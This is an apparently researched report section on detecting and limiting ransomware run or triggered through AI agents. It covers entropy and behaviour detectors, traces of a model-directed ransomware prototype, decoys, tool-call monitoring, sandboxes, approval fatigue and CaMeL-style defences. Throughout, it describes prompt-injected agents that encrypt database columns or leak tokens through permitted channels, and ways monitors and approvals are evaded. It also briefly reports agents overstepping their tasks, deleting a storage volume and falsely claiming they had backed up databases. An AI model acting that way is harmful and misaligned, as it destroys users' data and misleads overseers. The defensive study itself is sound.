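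Compressed files have nearly as much entropy as encrypted ones, because compression removes repetition. Ineza, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware*, note that Word's DOCX files are ZIP archives and often look like encrypted data, which causes false alarms. They also found that encrypting each additional tenth of a file raised median entropy by about 0.35 bits for XLS spreadsheets but only 0.0036 bits for MP4 videos. A detector that looks for high entropy would therefore flag ordinary videos, and one that looks for a rise in entropy would barely register their encryption.

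Entropy is also unreliable for short pieces of data. A piece of 64 bytes can contain at most 64 different values, so its entropy can't exceed 6 bits even if it is perfectly random. Kim, Hong and Mannan (2026), in *Rhea*, explain that chance variation in such small samples makes plain, compressed and encrypted data hard to tell apart. Their system instead checks whether a file still follows the rules of its format. It detected almost all encryption of text, PDF, ZIP and modern Office files, even when only one byte had changed. But it examines copies made at quiet times, such as overnight, so it may not find the damage until hours later.

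The same idea would work in a database. The JADEPUFFER agent stored its encrypted records as text using about 64 different characters, which limits their entropy to roughly 6 bits per character. A detector with a threshold just below 8 bits would have missed them. In TrendAI's support-ticket test, where an agent encrypted a column of email addresses, a check for the @ sign would have detected the encryption without measuring entropy.

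### UNVEIL and CryptoDrop

Two detectors published in 2016 identify ransomware by what it does to files instead of by its code. *UNVEIL* (Kharraz, Arshad and colleagues) describes a system that tests suspicious programs before they reach users. The system creates a realistic set of documents, pictures and other files, runs the program in a virtual machine, and records how the program reads, writes and deletes them. Ransomware repeats the same sequence on file after file, such as reading a document and then overwriting it. The system also takes screenshots to detect ransomware that locks the screen.

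UNVEIL found 13,637 ransomware samples among 148,223 pieces of suspected malware. When they were first submitted, 72% of these samples went undetected by every antivirus scanner on VirusTotal. Kharraz and colleagues estimate that UNVEIL caught 96.3% of the ransomware, and they found no false alarms when they checked the results. They used entropy only for this check, not for detection. The method needs a suspicious program to test, so it would not help against a hijacked agent, to which the attacker sends only text.

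*CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, by Scaife, Carter and colleagues, describes CryptoDrop, which runs on the user's computer and checks for three signs of ransomware: a file's type changes, its new contents bear no resemblance to the old, and a program writes data that is more random than the data it reads. The third check helps with compressed documents, which are already quite random, because even a small increase counts. Each suspicious operation adds to the program's score. When the score gets too high, CryptoDrop pauses the program and asks the user whether to let it continue.

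CryptoDrop stopped all 492 working ransomware samples in the test. The median loss was 10 of 5,099 files, and the worst was 33. Among 30 ordinary Windows programs, it raised one false alarm, over the compression program 7-zip, and none of the 30 showed all three changes. Very small files delayed detection, because the similarity test doesn't work below 512 bytes. One sample, which started with the smallest files, encrypted 29 files before CryptoDrop stopped it. When the researchers removed the very small files and ran the sample again, it encrypted only 7.

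CryptoDrop could also detect an agent that encrypts a folder by mistake, but its prompt to the user might not help. A bookkeeper who had asked an agent to secure some client records would probably approve the encryption without knowing that nobody was saving the key, since the alarm would show only that files were changing.

### A detector for the first encrypted file

Some ransomware spreads its work over several files, for example by reading the original, writing the ciphertext to a new file and then deleting the original. Each file's history can look harmless when examined separately. *DEFEAT* (Ahmed, Kim and colleagues, 2026) groups all the events that concern one user file and compares the pattern with those of known ransomware. In a test on 67 ransomware families, its system was 99.2% accurate, compared with about 92% for the detectors UNVEIL, RWGuard and Peeler. It also recognised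 malicious behaviour in 49 samples from 24 families that it had not seen in training.

Ahmed and colleagues say the system can detect an attack at the first encrypted file, because the events from one file are enough for a decision. In their set-up, however, the computer only records events as they happen and the analysis runs later on the stored logs, so the tested version would not have stopped an attack in progress.

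The system raised 272 false alarms among 51,048 groups of events from ordinary programs, a rate of 0.53%. But among the 956 groups that resembled encryption, the rate was 28.4%. An agent that often compresses, converts or encrypts files as part of its work would produce many such groups.

### What still works on each route

| Signal | Attacker-run agent | Hijacked agent | Misdirected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
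| Known code | Weak if a model writes new code; useful if the attacker reuses a known program | None if the attacker sends only text | None |
| Many files changing quickly | Useful, unless the agent picks a few files or encrypts inside a database | The same | The same |
| Randomness or broken formats | Useful for files; a database needs its own check | The same | Useful, but the user may have asked for encryption |
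| Decoys | Useful if the agent searches widely | Useful if the planted text sends the agent beyond its task | Useful if the agent goes beyond its task |
| Tool calls that don't fit the task | Usually unavailable, because the criminal runs the agent | Strong | Strong |
| Traffic to a model provider | Useful only if the victim's machine contacts the model | Normal for this agent | Normal for this agent |

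Matching known malicious code is the least useful way to detect these attacks. Clark reports that no antivirus product recognised ENCFORGE, the encryption program in the second JADEPUFFER attack, when Sysdig analysed it, even though it was an ordinary compiled program. The equivalent for hijacked agents would be a list of known malicious texts. TrendAI argues against relying on such a list because an attacker can reword a text or have a model write new ones.

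File monitoring doesn't cover databases well. A database server writes to its own files all day, so a file monitor is unlikely to flag the activity when the server encrypts a column. A detector also has less time to respond. When ransomware works through a folder, the detector may catch it in time to save the remaining files, but a single database command can encrypt every customer's address, so a detector that waits for changed data may be too late to save any of it.

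### The traces of Ransomware 3.0

Raz and colleagues recorded the traces their prototype left in the server run in which the larger model refused to open the sensitive files but still encrypted nine of them. Disk activity was low, and network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. The most prominent spike in activity came while the malware was waiting for the model to choose files, so the researchers attributed it to something else running on the server.

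Raz and colleagues conclude that ransomware directed by a model leaves much fainter traces than earlier kinds, which read and rewrite large amounts of data. They attribute this to the model choosing only the most valuable files. That is probably right, but it means the traces are faint because there are few files, not because a model chose them. A short script with a list of the same nine files would also have caused little disk activity. The researchers did not report running such a script, or conventional ransomware, on the same server for comparison.

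Their recording of system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, has a similar limitation. The plot shows calls for reading files but none for writing them, and Raz and colleagues take this to mean that the overwriting went undetected. But they plotted only the 15 most frequent types of call, and overwriting nine files may take too few write calls to make that list. A monitor that inspects every write, as CryptoDrop does, could still have examined the nine changed files.

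The network figure also depends on the set-up. This run encrypted files without copying them out, so the traffic was mostly text to and from the model. Stealing large files would have increased the traffic. Another machine carried the model's computing load.

The finding therefore applies to attacks that do their damage through a few files. A detector that reacts only after many changes is a poor defence against them. CryptoDrop's median loss was 10 files, so an attack on nine could be over before it reacted. An attacker who wants to halt a whole company would usually have to encrypt many more files, which would leave more to detect.

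A selective attacker may be easier to catch with decoys. The prototype's models chose files by name and found 63% to 69% of the sensitive ones. If they were as likely to choose a decoy with a name such as "passwords", a single decoy would have roughly a two-in-three chance of being chosen. With three decoys and independent choices, the chance that the malware chose at least one would be about 95% to 97%. Raz and colleagues recommend such decoys but did not test them.

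### Decoys for agents

TrendAI suggests putting fake records in sensitive tables, such as an invented customer, passport or login token, and raising an alarm whenever an agent accesses one. It says no legitimate task involves these records, which is true for an agent that looks up one customer at a time. But an agent that counts all customers or prepares a monthly report would read the fake customer too, so the alarm has to take the agent's job into account.

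A fake credential can trigger an alert when an agent reads it or when someone tries to log in with it. An attempted login is much stronger evidence of theft, because there is no ordinary reason to use a credential that doesn't give access to anything. It can reveal a theft that nobody noticed at the time, but by then the thief probably also has the real credentials from the same table.

Detecting the read takes more work because PostgreSQL can run a check automatically when a row changes but not when someone reads it. To notice that an agent has read a fake token, the organisation has to inspect or log the results the database returns.

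Planted text can also serve as a decoy for an agent, because a language model may act on text that an ordinary scanner would only copy or ignore. The JADEPUFFER agent acted on such text, but one case doesn't show how often this would work.

### Tool calls that don't fit the task

An agent's owner usually knows what its job is, and so has an advantage over someone monitoring an ordinary computer. An agent that sorts support tickets has no reason to install a database extension or open a table of login tokens. TrendAI proposes alarms for both, and for a query that ends a protected transaction and then writes data. It also suggests limiting the number of tool calls per task.

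TrendAI prefers fixed rules of this kind to systems that learn an agent's normal behaviour, because a model may carry out the same task differently each time and set off false alarms. These rules work well only when an agent's job is narrow, whereas a coding agent may have to install software, change databases and read configuration files.

A user may not notice when an agent makes an extra tool call that leaks data. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes an attack in which a hijacked agent completes its task and then sends a record of it to a logging tool that the attacker controls. The user sees much the same answer as they would without the attack. The list of tool calls shows one extra entry, which looks like routine record-keeping unless someone checks where the data went.

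Credential theft is often easier to detect from a sequence of tool calls than from any single call. Many agents read secrets and many send messages, but a message that contains text from a table of tokens is far more suspicious than either step alone. To detect this, a monitor has to compare what one tool returned with what the agent passed to the next. TrendAI recommends logging the full input and output of every call, along with the content that triggered it, so that an investigator can trace a strange database command back to a particular ticket.

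### Traffic to models and talkative code

Malware that gets its instructions from a model has to contact that model. A payroll server that suddenly connects to a model provider is worth investigating, and Raz and colleagues recommend restricting such connections to approved providers. In their recording, network activity rose and fell with the requests to the model, and there were steady, repeated requests while the model was refusing to extract the files' contents.

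Contact with AI models is of little use as a signal on a developer's computer, where coding agents contact models all day. The signal is also absent from the victim's machine if the criminal's agent runs elsewhere and sends only commands to it, as the JADEPUFFER agent did. Sysdig could still observe other traces on that machine, such as the scheduled connections to the attacker's server.

The JADEPUFFER agent wrote comments explaining the purpose of its code, and Clark recommends using such comments for detection. They can save an investigator a lot of time. They are less reliable for flagging an attack, because models also comment harmless code, and malicious code may have no comments. The Ransomware 3.0 prototype, for example, prompted its models to leave them out. Comments can also be wrong, like the JADEPUFFER agent's unsupported claim that it had copied the databases before deleting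 them.

### How well agent logs reveal attacks

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how well a detector can recognise attacks from tool calls alone. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Zavrak compared detectors that saw only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, with detectors that also used the text of each call and response.

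Detectors did much better when they used the text. Zavrak scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Outward details alone gave a score of 0.64, and adding the text raised it to as much as 0.975. The top-scoring detector caught 92.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7.1% of normal sessions. The text probably helps because hijacked agents often call the same tools as usual but with different contents.

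A detector can look much better than it is when the same tasks appear in both training and testing. This overlap raised the score for outward details from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task, which helped it guess which sessions came from the attacked set. Zavrak's main results avoid this problem by testing on tasks that were absent from training.

The detectors have other weaknesses. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784. Another of Zavrak's detectors caught only 37% of the attacks that changed just a tool's input, such as a file name, although this figure comes from 57 sessions. All the attacks in the main dataset targeted one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detectors may have partly recognised that model's writing style. They also classify a session only after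 it has finished, which is useful for an investigation but too late to stop an encryption command.

Zavrak's review of earlier work suggests that no approach is clearly best. MindGuard had a reported average precision of 94% to 99% in detecting malicious tools, but it needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial model don't have. Another detector raised false alarms on two-thirds of normal data. The studies used different attacks and datasets, so their figures can't be compared directly.

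### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls and one of them is malicious. A detector catches every malicious call and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones:

999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

More generally, let *p* be the share of calls that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious calls that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

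rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In the example, only about 0.1% of alarms are true, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all calls correctly. *r* is already perfect, so it can't be improved. To get one false alarm for each true one, the company would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

The published tests don't show this problem because attacks are common in them. Zavrak's main dataset has about six attacked sessions for every normal one. If only one session in 10,000 were an attack, the top-scoring detector would raise about 710 false alarms per 10,000 sessions and still miss the attack 7% of the time. Staff who must check hundreds of harmless sessions for each real attack will soon stop looking closely.

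### Combining signals

Scaife and colleagues argue that requiring several signals at once makes false alarms much rarer, because the probabilities multiply. If two independent signals each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, both will appear in only one harmless call in a million. The company in the example would then get about one false alarm for each true one. But if each signal catches 90% of attacks, requiring both catches only 81%.

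Signals are rarely fully independent. A program that compresses a folder reads many files and writes data that looks random, so it can trigger two signals while doing nothing harmful. If a tenth of the harmless calls that trigger one signal also trigger the other, the company gets 100 false alarms for each true one, compared with 1,000 for a single signal and one if the two signals were independent.

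Signals from different sources are more likely to add new information. High entropy and a broken file format both come from the same changed data, while a login with a fake credential or a tool call outside the agent's job does not depend on what the files contain. A company can also use one signal to decide when to look for others. Kim and colleagues describe a detector called CANCAL that monitors decoy files and starts a more thorough check only when one changes.

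An alarm with very few false positives is worth acting on without a second signal, especially if waiting for one would let the damage happen. In TrendAI's support-ticket test, a fake customer record in the table would have triggered an alarm, but only as the agent encrypted the real customers' addresses too. The agent installed the encryption extension just before that, so an alarm on the installation would have saved the addresses if it had stopped the agent immediately.

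## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

A limit that makes the harmful step impossible works even when nobody has recognised the attack, whereas an alarm saves data only if someone or something reacts in time. In the conference talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025), two of NVIDIA's security staff, advise designers to assume that prompt injection will succeed, and add that "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it".

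A support-ticket agent that reads one new ticket and sets its priority to 1, 2 or 3 only needs to read the text of one database row and change one value in it. The agent in TrendAI's encryption test had this job but could also rewrite the customer table, and the agent in its token-theft test could read a table of login tokens, though neither agent needed that access.

### Least privilege in files and databases

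Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. For the ticket agent, an administrator can create a database account that can only read the ticket table and update its priority column. With that account, the agent can't encrypt customers' addresses, install an extension or open the token table, whatever instructions a ticket contains. Setting up the account takes some work, and somebody has to revise its permissions when the agent's job changes.

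TrendAI lists ordinary role-based permissions among the defences that are not enough, citing its encryption test. But the permissions in that test were broader than the job required, so the test does not show that narrower ones would fail.

TrendAI's point is stronger when an agent needs only part of a table, as the bank's passport agent did. PostgreSQL's row-level security could have limited that agent to the current customer's record. The program that starts the agent has to set the customer for each database session, and the agent must not be able to change that setting.

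TrendAI also recommends splitting the work between two agents with separate credentials. One reads the ticket and can't write anything, while the other can change a priority but never sees the ticket's text. The reading agent passes on only a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3, and a program rejects anything else. Without this fixed format, the reading agent could forward the planted text and the writing agent might obey it.

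An attacker could still cause a ticket to be given the wrong priority. If the agent chooses the ticket number, the attacker could also change the priority of other tickets, which the program can prevent by filling in the number itself. The reading agent should also have no access to secrets, because even a choice of priority can leak them slowly. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so an attacker who could see the priorities would need at least 81 tickets to extract a 128-bit token.

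An administrator can protect original files by letting an agent read them in one folder and write only to another. This doesn't work when the job is to change the originals. The bookkeeper's agent that "secured" a folder needed permission to rewrite the files in it, and that permission also let it ruin them. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

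### Sandboxes

It is hard to list in advance everything a coding agent will need, so developers often confine it to part of the machine with a sandbox. A sandbox limits what a program can access, and the operating system usually enforces the limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent's commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Both restrictions are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any login key it can read, and without the file limit, it could alter files outside the sandbox and gain network access that way.

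Inside the boundary, the agent can work without asking permission for each command. This reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, which shows that a limit can make an agent more convenient to use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

A sandbox may cover less than its user expects. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The agent's file tools follow separate permission rules, and local connectors to other services run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, in some modes without asking the user. On Windows, or if a required component is missing, commands run without a sandbox unless the user changes the set-up. An administrator can block the retries and prevent the program from starting without the sandbox. Running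 the whole agent in a container or virtual machine puts all its tools behind one boundary.

Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed agent can still leak what it can read if the sandbox allows any outgoing connection, and that it can still alter a project folder it has permission to write to. An agent could therefore encrypt an entire project even if the sandbox works correctly.

The sandbox would do almost nothing to protect the ticket agent's database, because the agent needs access to it. Sandboxes also take upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

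### Allowed lists for outgoing connections

An allowlist restricts a program to contacting only the servers on the list. The ticket agent needs to reach only its database and its model provider, so an allowlist limited to those two would prevent it from downloading ransomware or uploading tokens to a stranger's server.

The list of approved destinations would not prevent encryption inside the database, which needs no outside connection. It would not have stopped TrendAI's token theft either, because the tokens left through the company's own support site. Longer lists give an attacker more options. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft Teams service, and the malware in the Nx attack published stolen secrets on GitHub, which many developers need for their work.

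For a narrow job, the list is short and rarely changes, but a coding agent regularly needs new sources of software and documentation. If its user has to approve each one, the list adds to the approval prompts that sandboxing was supposed to reduce.

### Services that keep secrets from the agent

An agent can't reveal a credential it has never had. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. The agent sends its code to an intermediary program, called a proxy, with a separate credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example by confirming that the code is going to the right branch of the project. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

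A hijacked agent can still use the secret through the proxy, so the protection depends on what the proxy checks. In the PocketOS case, an agent used a token intended for web domains to delete a storage volume. A proxy that attached the token only to requests about domains would have blocked the deletion, but one that attached it to every request to the hosting company would have let the deletion through.

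This arrangement would protect the ticket agent's database password but not the customers' login tokens, which are stored in a table that the agent can read if its account has access. Each service also needs a proxy that someone has to build and maintain, and the proxy becomes a valuable target because it holds the real keys.

### Human approval and how quickly it wears out

Requiring approval makes sense for rare actions that could be either right or disastrous, such as deleting a storage volume. The ticket agent hardly needs it, because changing a ticket's priority is routine and an administrator can ban everything else outright.

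Many coding agents ask for permission far more often than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% figure alone proves little, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

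The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode, which reviews commands automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers whose own work is at risk might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. Neither point seems enough to explain the gap between the testers and the classifier.

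Smaller studies also found that people stop reading prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. Of these 105, users had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files in 31.

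TrendAI recommends showing the reviewer the raw tool call instead of the agent's description of it. This makes sense because the agent in TrendAI's encryption test described its work as an ordinary change of priority. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such details help. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

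| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

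The exact details helped, but people who saw them still approved more than two in five harmful requests. The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent unless the reviewer remembered earlier steps. A command that rewrites every customer's address should be easier to recognise. Even so, volunteers with the best screen approved 7 of the 40 requests whose harm was visible in the request itself. They were also expecting attacks, because half the requests were harmful. Someone who sees one attack in 10,000 prompts would probably be less alert.

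TrendAI insists that the reviewer be a person, because planted text could mislead an automated reviewer too. That risk is real, but a person facing a constant stream of approval prompts gets tired and reviews them poorly. A classifier can review the prompts and leave a few serious decisions to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Letting users set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Those who set rules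 saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower.

The rules failed mainly because participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the actions when prompted. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

### Fixed rules on tool calls

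An administrator who knows an agent's job can write firmer rules than these users did. TrendAI proposes a proxy between the agent and the database that permits only listed operations on listed tables and columns. The ticket agent's list would include only reading a ticket and changing its priority. The proxy would block any command to install an encryption extension, as well as the combined command that escaped read-only mode in the token-theft test.

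TrendAI reasons that its encryption attack would fail against such a system because the proxy would block the installation of the extension. If an administrator had already installed the extension for another purpose, the proxy would still have to refuse the change to the customer table, which is not on the list. This assumes a well-configured system, and TrendAI gives no test results.

A proxy can have bugs, as the supposedly read-only connector in the token-theft test did. TrendAI therefore advises organisations to check the source code of such software and pin the version they use, so that an update can't change it unnoticed. Database permissions should enforce the same restrictions in case the proxy fails.

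Some evidence suggests that fixed rules need not make agents much less able to do ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested Progent, which checks tools and their inputs against rules, on AgentDojo. This benchmark gives agents simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with and without planted instructions. Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, the same number as SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes. But 20 more of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent than against SecureClaw.

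A rule that checks one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report and send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a system can refuse the message only if it tracks where the report's contents came from.

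### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 while working with Google DeepMind, keeps track of this and prevents planted text from choosing the agent's actions. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. One model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools.

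For the ticket agent, CaMeL would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the trusted instruction to set the new ticket's priority. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, asks the reading model for a number from 1 to 3 and saves the answer.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the ticket and labels its text as untrusted.
3. The reading model returns a number. The interpreter accepts nothing else.
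4. The interpreter checks the rules for changing a priority and then saves the number.

If an attacker submits a ticket asking for the customer table to be encrypted, the ticket reaches only the reading model, which can't run commands. The program has no step that touches the customer table and the ticket can't add one, so the attacker can influence only the number.

Fixing the plan in advance is not enough when untrusted data determines where something goes. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes could make the model that reads them return the attacker's address instead. The plan would not change, but the document would go to the attacker.

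CaMeL deals with this by attaching labels, called capabilities, to data. Like Hardy's capabilities, they attach authority to the thing itself, but here the thing is a piece of data. Each label records where a value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the record. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the interpreter might send the document only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise refuse or ask the user.

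Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and policies that often require user approval bring back approval fatigue. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Later reruns confirm that CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in the benchmarks, but it leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, none of the 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as Progent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with the policies off.

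Some of this security comes from the agent failing to complete its tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL was safe but did not finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. The model used in these runs often failed to write a complete program that the interpreter could run. An agent can avoid being hijacked just by stopping early, so attack success rates mean little without task completion rates.

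CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to others. With policies off, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

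Even without the policies, a fixed plan provides much of the protection. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests required actions that the plan for the user's task would never contain. TrendAI's encryption attack on the ticket agent would also require such actions. The plan offers little protection when the user's task is to follow instructions in a file. In one such case, the planning model wrote a program that carried out any instructions in the file, and attacks succeeded.

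### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Companies increasingly use several agents together, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each one separately is not enough. In their demonstration, three agents were all running CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained planted text. The second included a summary of this data in its instructions to the third, which treated the whole message as trusted and emailed the details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, for the same reason that TrendAI's ticket agents exchange only two numbers.

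In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the test was too easy to show how much multi-CaMeL adds to the best models. A stronger attacker might succeed against the undefended model.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. For example, a program can change a public variable only if a secret condition is met. If the condition isn't met, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. The researchers designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels follow such flows. RANDORI, the agent they built with it, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did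 with its policies on. Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. This worked because a label can show that a payment request came from an untrusted file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. CaMeL checks each call as it comes, so it may block the last step after the agent has made changes that someone has to undo. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a mathematical model and searches it for a path that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer without approval. If it finds one, it returns the path to the planning model as feedback, and the planning model can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

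Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally look at the screen after every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write alternatives for whatever might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could sometimes steer the agent into the wrong alternative, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

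### Which limits would protect the ticket agent

The table shows how each limit would affect the ticket agent if planted text had already led the model to attempt one of TrendAI's two attacks, either encrypting every customer's address or posting the login tokens as a comment.

| Limit | Stops mass encryption? | Stops theft of tokens? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the token table | No | Yes | Damage to any table the agent can change |
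| Permission to change only the priority column | Yes | Yes, because the agent can't post a comment | Wrong priorities; a slow leak through them if the agent can read tokens |
| Row-level security on all tables, set to the current customer | No, but it confines the damage to one customer | No, but it confines the theft to one customer's tokens | Harm to that customer |
| Separate reading and writing agents with a fixed format | Yes | Yes, apart from a slow leak | Wrong priorities |
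| Sandbox or container | No | No | Anything the database connection allows |
| Allowed list for outgoing connections | No | No | Leaks through the company's own site |
| Service that holds the agent's database password | No | No | Anything the service lets the agent do with the password |
| Human approval of the raw tool call | Only if the reviewer notices | Only if the reviewer notices | Whatever the reviewer approves |
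| Fixed rules for tables and columns | Yes | Yes | Wrong priorities |
| CaMeL | Yes | Yes | Wrong priorities |

The sandbox, the allowlist and the password service fail here because both attacks stay inside the company's database and website. These defences would help much more with a coding agent on a developer's laptop, where the dangers include downloaded malware and stolen keys.

TrendAI also suggests instructing the model to treat tickets as data and using a classifier to screen for planted text. It says these measures make attacks harder, but argues that neither should decide whether an agent may act. The table leaves them out because they make the model less likely to be deceived but do nothing once it is deceived.

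### Whether tight limits make an agent useless

People use agents because they can deal with situations that nobody planned for, and every limit rules out some way of doing so. An agent that needs a new permission for each unexpected step may save its user little time. This is the main practical objection to tight limits, and the performance lost with CaMeL gives it some support. Most customers would not accept losing half the completed banking tasks or over 40% of a leading model's performance at operating a computer.

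The objection is much weaker for the ticket agent, which doesn't need access to the customer and token tables to set a priority. Progent's result suggests that rules on tool calls can preserve more of an agent's usefulness than CaMeL does, and Claude Code's sandbox reduced interruptions. Restrictions get in the way more when nobody can say in advance what the job will require, as with a general assistant or a coding agent.

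Some of the tasks that CaMeL fails are also unsafe for any agent to do unsupervised. A user who asks an agent to follow a file's payment instructions gives the file's author control of the account. Garby and colleagues' agent could complete such tasks because its plan can explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted. Both successful attacks on the agent depended on this permission. When the researchers removed the permission, the attacks failed, but so did some legitimate payments.

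An organisation can set different restrictions for different kinds of work. It can give an agent that sorts tickets an account with few permissions, and let a coding agent work freely on a project copy that contains no production keys. The strictest designs make most sense for agents that must read strangers' text and can also move money or change important records, because an unfinished task there does much less harm than a hijacked agent.

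## Getting data back and cancelling stolen credentials

Even a tightly restricted agent can ruin the data it needs for its work. If the owner has a clean copy, restoring it works equally well whether a criminal ran the agent, an outsider hijacked it or the agent made a mistake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes standard procedures for undoing agents' actions, which would protect users from malfunctioning or hijacked agents. It acknowledges that users might then monitor their agents less carefully.

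The motive affects how the owner should store the backup copies, because an attacker has a strong reason to destroy them, while an agent that makes a mistake may leave them alone.

### Copies the agent can't destroy

A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. Many file systems use copy-on-write, which leaves existing data in place and writes later changes elsewhere. This means a snapshot takes almost no time to create and uses extra space only for what changes. But it usually sits on the same storage as the original, so the owner can lose both at once.

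File versioning, which offered victims of the Codefinger attacks a way to recover, keeps the earlier version whenever a program overwrites a file.

Some storage services can also lock a backup for a set time, such as 30 days. Until the lock expires, the service refuses requests to change or delete the backup. In the strictest mode, this includes requests from the owner's administrator. The owner has to pay for the storage until the lock expires.

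With delayed deletion, a service hides a deleted item for some days before erasing it. This doesn't protect a file that an agent encrypts by overwriting it, because the delay applies only to deletions.

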